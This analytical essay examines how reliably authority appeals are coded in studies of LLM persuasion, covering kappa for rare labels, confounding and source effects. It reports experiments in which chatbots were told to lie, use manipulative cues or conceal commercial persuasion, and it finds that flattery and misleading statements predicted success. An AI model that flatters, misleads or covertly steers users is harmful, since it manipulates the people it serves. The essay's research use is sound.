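A count of authority appeals can predict persuasion only if coders agree on what counts as one. Their agreement is hard to test when appeals are rare, because two coders who leave the label off nearly every conversation will agree nearly all the time, even if they define authority quite differently.

### Why a rare label gets a low kappa

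Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the coders' agreement with what they would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of conversations on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each applied the label at random, but as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

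Jones and colleagues had two people code 140 conversations. The coders agreed about authority in 95 percent of them, but kappa was only 0.56. To see why, suppose that each coder marked 6 percent of the conversations. That figure is an assumption, taken from the rate in the full set of conversations, and the rate in these 140 may have been different. By chance, both coders would mark a conversation 0.36 percent of the time (0.06 × 0.06) and both would leave it unmarked 88.36 percent of the time (0.94 × 0.94). Chance agreement is therefore 0.887:

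κ = (0.95 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.56

If one coder applied the label to 6 percent of conversations and another never used it, they would agree on 94 percent of conversations, but kappa would be 0.

Two of the study's other labels show the same effect. The agreement figure for opening questions is calculated from kappa and the label's frequency.

| Label | Share of LLM conversations | Raw agreement | Kappa |
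|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader concedes | 4.0% | 96% | 0.48 |
| Persuader appeals to authority | 6.5% | 95% | 0.56 |
| Participant opens with a question | 48.6% | about 93% | 0.86 |

The coders probably agreed slightly less often about opening questions than about authority, but kappa was much higher for opening questions. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which would be only about 50 percent for opening questions because about half the conversations open with one.

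### What the coders disagreed about

It's tempting to dismiss the low kappa as a side effect of the formula. But the coders may have had real trouble recognising authority. These invented counts would produce the reported figures:

| | Second coder: authority | Second coder: no authority |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: authority | 5 | 3 |
| First coder: no authority | 4 | 128 |

At least one coder found authority in 12 conversations, but both found it in only 5. Nearly all of the 95 percent agreement comes from the 128 conversations in which neither coder found it. Kappa is imprecise with so few cases. If one coder had coded a single conversation differently, kappa could have been as low as 0.47 or as high as 0.64.

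Jones and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha for the two people and the LLM tagger together, which was 0.70 for authority. Alpha is roughly an average over the pairs of coders, so agreement between the tagger and each person seems to have been higher than agreement between the two people. That doesn't make the tagger a better coder than they were. The researchers chose the final tagger by comparing several prompts and model settings against the same human labels, so it may do worse on conversations that weren't used to choose it.

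All 140 conversations came from the third experiment, in which the persuader was GPT-4.5. Nobody checked the tagger on GPT-5 or on human persuaders, so tagging errors could easily explain the small difference in how often LLMs and humans appealed to authority (6.5 and 5.9 percent).

Mistakes in a rare label can also hide its effect. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 conversations contain an authority appeal, and that a tagger finds 48 of them and wrongly labels 19 of the other 940. It correctly classifies about 98 percent of the conversations without an appeal, but more than a quarter of its authority labels are wrong. If the persuader succeeds 60 percent of the time with an appeal and 70 percent without, the rates calculated from the tagger's labels would be about 63 and 70 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, and a study of ordinary size might miss it.

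### Agreement in other studies

Kappas from different studies are hard to compare because each depends partly on how common the label is. Suppose another team's coders also agreed about authority in 95 percent of conversations, but each coder marked it as present in 20 percent. Their kappa would be about 0.84, compared with 0.56 for Jones and colleagues, but the higher kappa wouldn't show that their definition was clearer.

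In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, three language models (Qwen3, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Phi-4) each labelled all 10,600 persuader turns. They agreed less as the labels became more specific.

| What the models had to decide | Kappa between pairs of models | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or conversation management | 0.66–0.75 | Not reported |
| Category | 0.44–0.62 | 47.5% |
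| Strategy | 0.38–0.54 | 34.1% |

One of the categories is "Authority / Expertise", but these kappas measure agreement across all the labels together. The models' agreement on authority alone could be higher or lower.

The models disagreed widely on another label, guilt. Qwen3 labelled guilt appeals in 104 dialogues, Mistral in 35 and Phi-4 in 36, but all three agreed on only 16. Dialogues labelled with guilt had a donation rate about 23 percentage points lower, whichever model did the labelling. The researchers reasonably treat this as a sign that the result is robust, but the models mostly labelled different dialogues, so their labels may not have measured quite the same thing.

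### Do authority appeals go with success or failure?

Researchers have linked authority, or something close to it, to outcomes in several sets of conversations.

| Study | What the label covers | Link with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Appeals to experts, research or institutions | Negative (odds ratio 0.56, p = .009) |
| Moore and colleagues, own experiment | The speaker's own credibility | Negative (b = −0.097, p = .048) |
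| Moore and colleagues, DebateGPT | The speaker's own credibility | Negative (β = −0.161, p = .031) |
| *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* | The "Authority / Expertise" category | Not significant |

The negative results in the table support one another less than they appear to, because Jones and colleagues mainly counted appeals to third parties, while Moore and colleagues counted speakers vouching for themselves.

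An odds ratio of 0.56 would lower a 70 percent chance of success to about 57 percent. Jones and colleagues tagged 3,563 conversations, but this estimate uses only those in which an LLM argued against the participant's original answer. Authority appeared in only about 190 LLM conversations, and in some of those the participant already agreed with the LLM.

The researchers then put the tactics into one statistical model to separate the effects of tactics that tend to occur together. Flattery (odds ratio 1.83) and misleading statements (1.58) still predicted success, but authority was no longer a significant predictor.

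Moore and colleagues analyzed 32 dialogues with GPT-5. They averaged the ethos scores of the persuader's messages in each dialogue and adjusted for the participant's initial belief. The ethos coefficient seems to be expressed as a fraction of the belief scale. If so, a dialogue one standard deviation higher in ethos moved people about 10 points less on a 100-point scale.

But the result only just reached significance, and the coefficient for logos was nearly the same size (b = −0.091, p = .112). These figures are not good evidence that ethos puts people off while logical argument doesn't.

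The larger sample, DebateGPT, is more convincing. It contains 750 debates from an earlier study of GPT-4's persuasiveness. After adjusting for the topic, the type of debate and people's initial agreement, Moore and colleagues found that a one standard deviation increase in ethos was associated with about 15 percent lower odds of ending at a higher level of agreement. In a third sample of 84 dialogues, however, they found no significant link between ethos and whether a participant belonged to the group whose beliefs moved most. They describe the analysis of rhetoric as exploratory.

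In the donation study, 545 of the 1,017 dialogues ended in a donation. None of the categories was significantly linked to donating on its own, whichever model did the labelling. Together, they explained only about 1.5 percent of the variation in who donated. Adding how positive and how interested the potential donor sounded raised this to about 8 percent. The persuaders were people asking for money for a children's charity, so the result may not apply to chatbots that argue about physics or politics.

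Akbulut and colleagues tested the link between tactics and outcomes on a much larger scale. In nine studies, 10,101 participants either discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read information cards. Afterwards they gave their views and chose whether to act on them, including with money.

When told to use manipulative cues, the model included at least one in 30.3 percent of its policy responses, up from 8.8 percent. However, how often it used the cues did not consistently predict how well it persuaded people. The researchers noted that a strong link would let developers estimate a model's effect on people from its behaviour before release. The result counts against that idea, but it isn't direct evidence about authority, because false expertise was not among the cues they counted.

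### Do chatbots cite authority when they are already losing?

Appeals to authority can correlate with failed persuasion without causing it. Suppose a chatbot cites experts more often when users push back, and those users are harder to persuade. Citations would then be more common in failed attempts even if they had no effect on the outcome.

| User | Authority appeal? | Conversations | Persuaded |
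|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes back | Yes | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Pushes back | No | 70 | 28 (40%) |
| Doesn't push back | Yes | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Doesn't push back | No | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| **All users** | **Yes** | **40** | **20 (50%)** |
| **All users** | **No** | **160** | **100 (62.5%)** |

The totals alone give an odds ratio of 0.6, close to Jones and colleagues' result, and might mislead a reader into concluding that citing experts backfires.

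Some of their evidence fits this explanation. LLMs appealed to authority more when the participant's original answer differed from the LLM's. This alone can't explain the odds ratio, because the researchers excluded participants who agreed with the LLM from the start. But the remaining participants could still differ in how hard they argued. The statistical model in which authority was no longer significant also controlled for whether participants disagreed openly or asked probing questions.

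Acknowledging the other person's view, as in "I see why you'd think that, but...", was associated with failure even more strongly than authority was (odds ratio 0.39), and it also lost its significance in the joint model. A persuader has little reason to write such a sentence to someone who already agrees, so it may be mostly a sign that the other person is resisting.

Jones and colleagues also analyzed the persuader's first message alone, before the persuader had much chance to respond to resistance. They adjusted for features of the participant's opening message, such as whether it expressed disagreement. Only flattery predicted success. This is weak evidence against the idea that citing experts drives people away, because very few first messages can have contained an authority appeal and the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

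Moore and colleagues' data could provide a better test, because participants reported their belief after every message from the persuader. Researchers could check whether ethos tends to appear after a participant's belief has stopped changing, and whether the belief changes again afterward. The published regressions average ethos over the whole dialogue, so they can't show whether the ethos came before or after the belief stopped changing.

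Timing can also make a tactic look more effective than it is. In the donation study, 72.2 percent of dialogues with a reciprocity appeal ended in a donation, compared with 52.2 percent of those without one. In the researchers' example of reciprocity, the persuader writes "That's great!" and offers to match the donation, presumably after the other person has agreed to give something.

### Do people distrust open appeals?

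Authority appeals might also fail because people notice them. A chatbot that vouches for its own honesty may remind users that it is trying to persuade them, and an expert it cites halfway through an argument may seem to be there only to help win it.

This could explain Moore and colleagues' results. They told the chatbot that it could lie, that it should build rapport and that it wanted the participant's trust, but personal credentials would sound false to participants who knew they were talking to software. The paper is unclear about whether they knew. According to its description of the procedure, the researchers told participants that they would talk to an AI system, but according to its ethics statement, they disclosed this only afterwards.

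Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared open and concealed persuasion. They asked 2,012 frequent eBook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, in which they had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to one of five language models, whose instructions varied by group.

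| Condition | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal its intent | 40.7% |

The results don't suggest that people reliably punish obvious persuasion. The chatbot told to hide its intent did much worse than the one that wasn't, probably because the instruction made it push less, and the warning and labels made no significant difference.

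Only 22.3 percent of people who used the chatbot told to persuade reported any bias, so the experiment is a weak test of how people react to persuasion they recognise. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuading chatbot, which suggests that people mind a little once they know.

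These results concern persuasion in general, and the chatbots could use many tactics besides authority. People might still distrust an expert's name or a claim of neutrality more than an enthusiastic description of a novel.

### Authority that never varies

A code for spoken appeals leaves out any authority the chatbot has simply because it is a chatbot. Adding a code for that wouldn't help if every conversation in the study involves one. The correlation between a code x and an outcome y is:

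r = covariance of x and y ÷ (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

If every conversation gets a 1 for "the speaker is a chatbot", that code never varies, so its standard deviation and its covariance with any other variable are both 0. The correlation is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

If an authority code is present in every conversation, its correlation with persuasion is undefined, which is different from a correlation of zero. Suppose a chatbot persuades 70 of 100 people. The data would look the same whether its status as a machine won over 40 of them or none, because there are no conversations without that status to compare. A code that is almost always present causes nearly the same problem. The covert Reddit accounts that Jaidka and Ahmed studied made some authority claim in nearly every comment, so a yes-or-no authority code would leave very few comments for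 comparison.

Explicit appeals to authority could also look weak if the chatbot itself always has authority. Someone who already treats it as an expert may gain little confidence from hearing that NASA agrees. The number of appeals could then be unrelated to persuasion, even if authority were one of the main reasons people believed the chatbot.

Researchers can measure a source's effect only by varying the source. Salvi and colleagues replaced the search page with a chatbot that described books neutrally. The share of people who chose a sponsored book rose by only 4.4 points, which was not significant, so being a chatbot seems to have added little. But this chatbot didn't recommend the sponsored books, so there was no advice for its authority to support. Nobody received the persuasive messages from a human bookseller, either, so the study can't show how much of the 61.2 percent, if any, was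 due to the source.

An experiment can also keep the chatbot the same and change what people know about it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had some participants play a language model going through its training, while others watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels. The role-play reduced the odds of persuasion by 42 percent (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.96).

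Fan and colleagues show that a chatbot's influence can depend on what people have learned beforehand, which a coder would never see in the transcript. It's unclear whether this learning worked by making the chatbot seem less of an authority. Trust in AI fell in both groups before they met the chatbot, with no significant difference between the groups. The role-play also included practice at writing credibility appeals, so participants may have become better at spotting them.

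A more direct experiment would use otherwise identical messages and randomly vary both whether they contain an authority appeal and whether readers think a chatbot or a person wrote them. The three explanations lead to different predictions for this experiment.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Chatbots cite authority when they meet resistance | An appeal added at random makes no difference |
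| People distrust open appeals | An added appeal makes the message less persuasive |
| Chatbots already have authority | The message persuades more under a chatbot's name, and an added appeal helps a chatbot less than it helps a person |

More than one of these could be true. Experiments with AI labels have already varied the apparent source, with mixed results. Also varying the appeal would show whether the source's own authority and the authority it invokes can substitute for each other. The experiment would need to test citing an expert separately from claiming expertise, since people might accept the first from a chatbot but dismiss the second.
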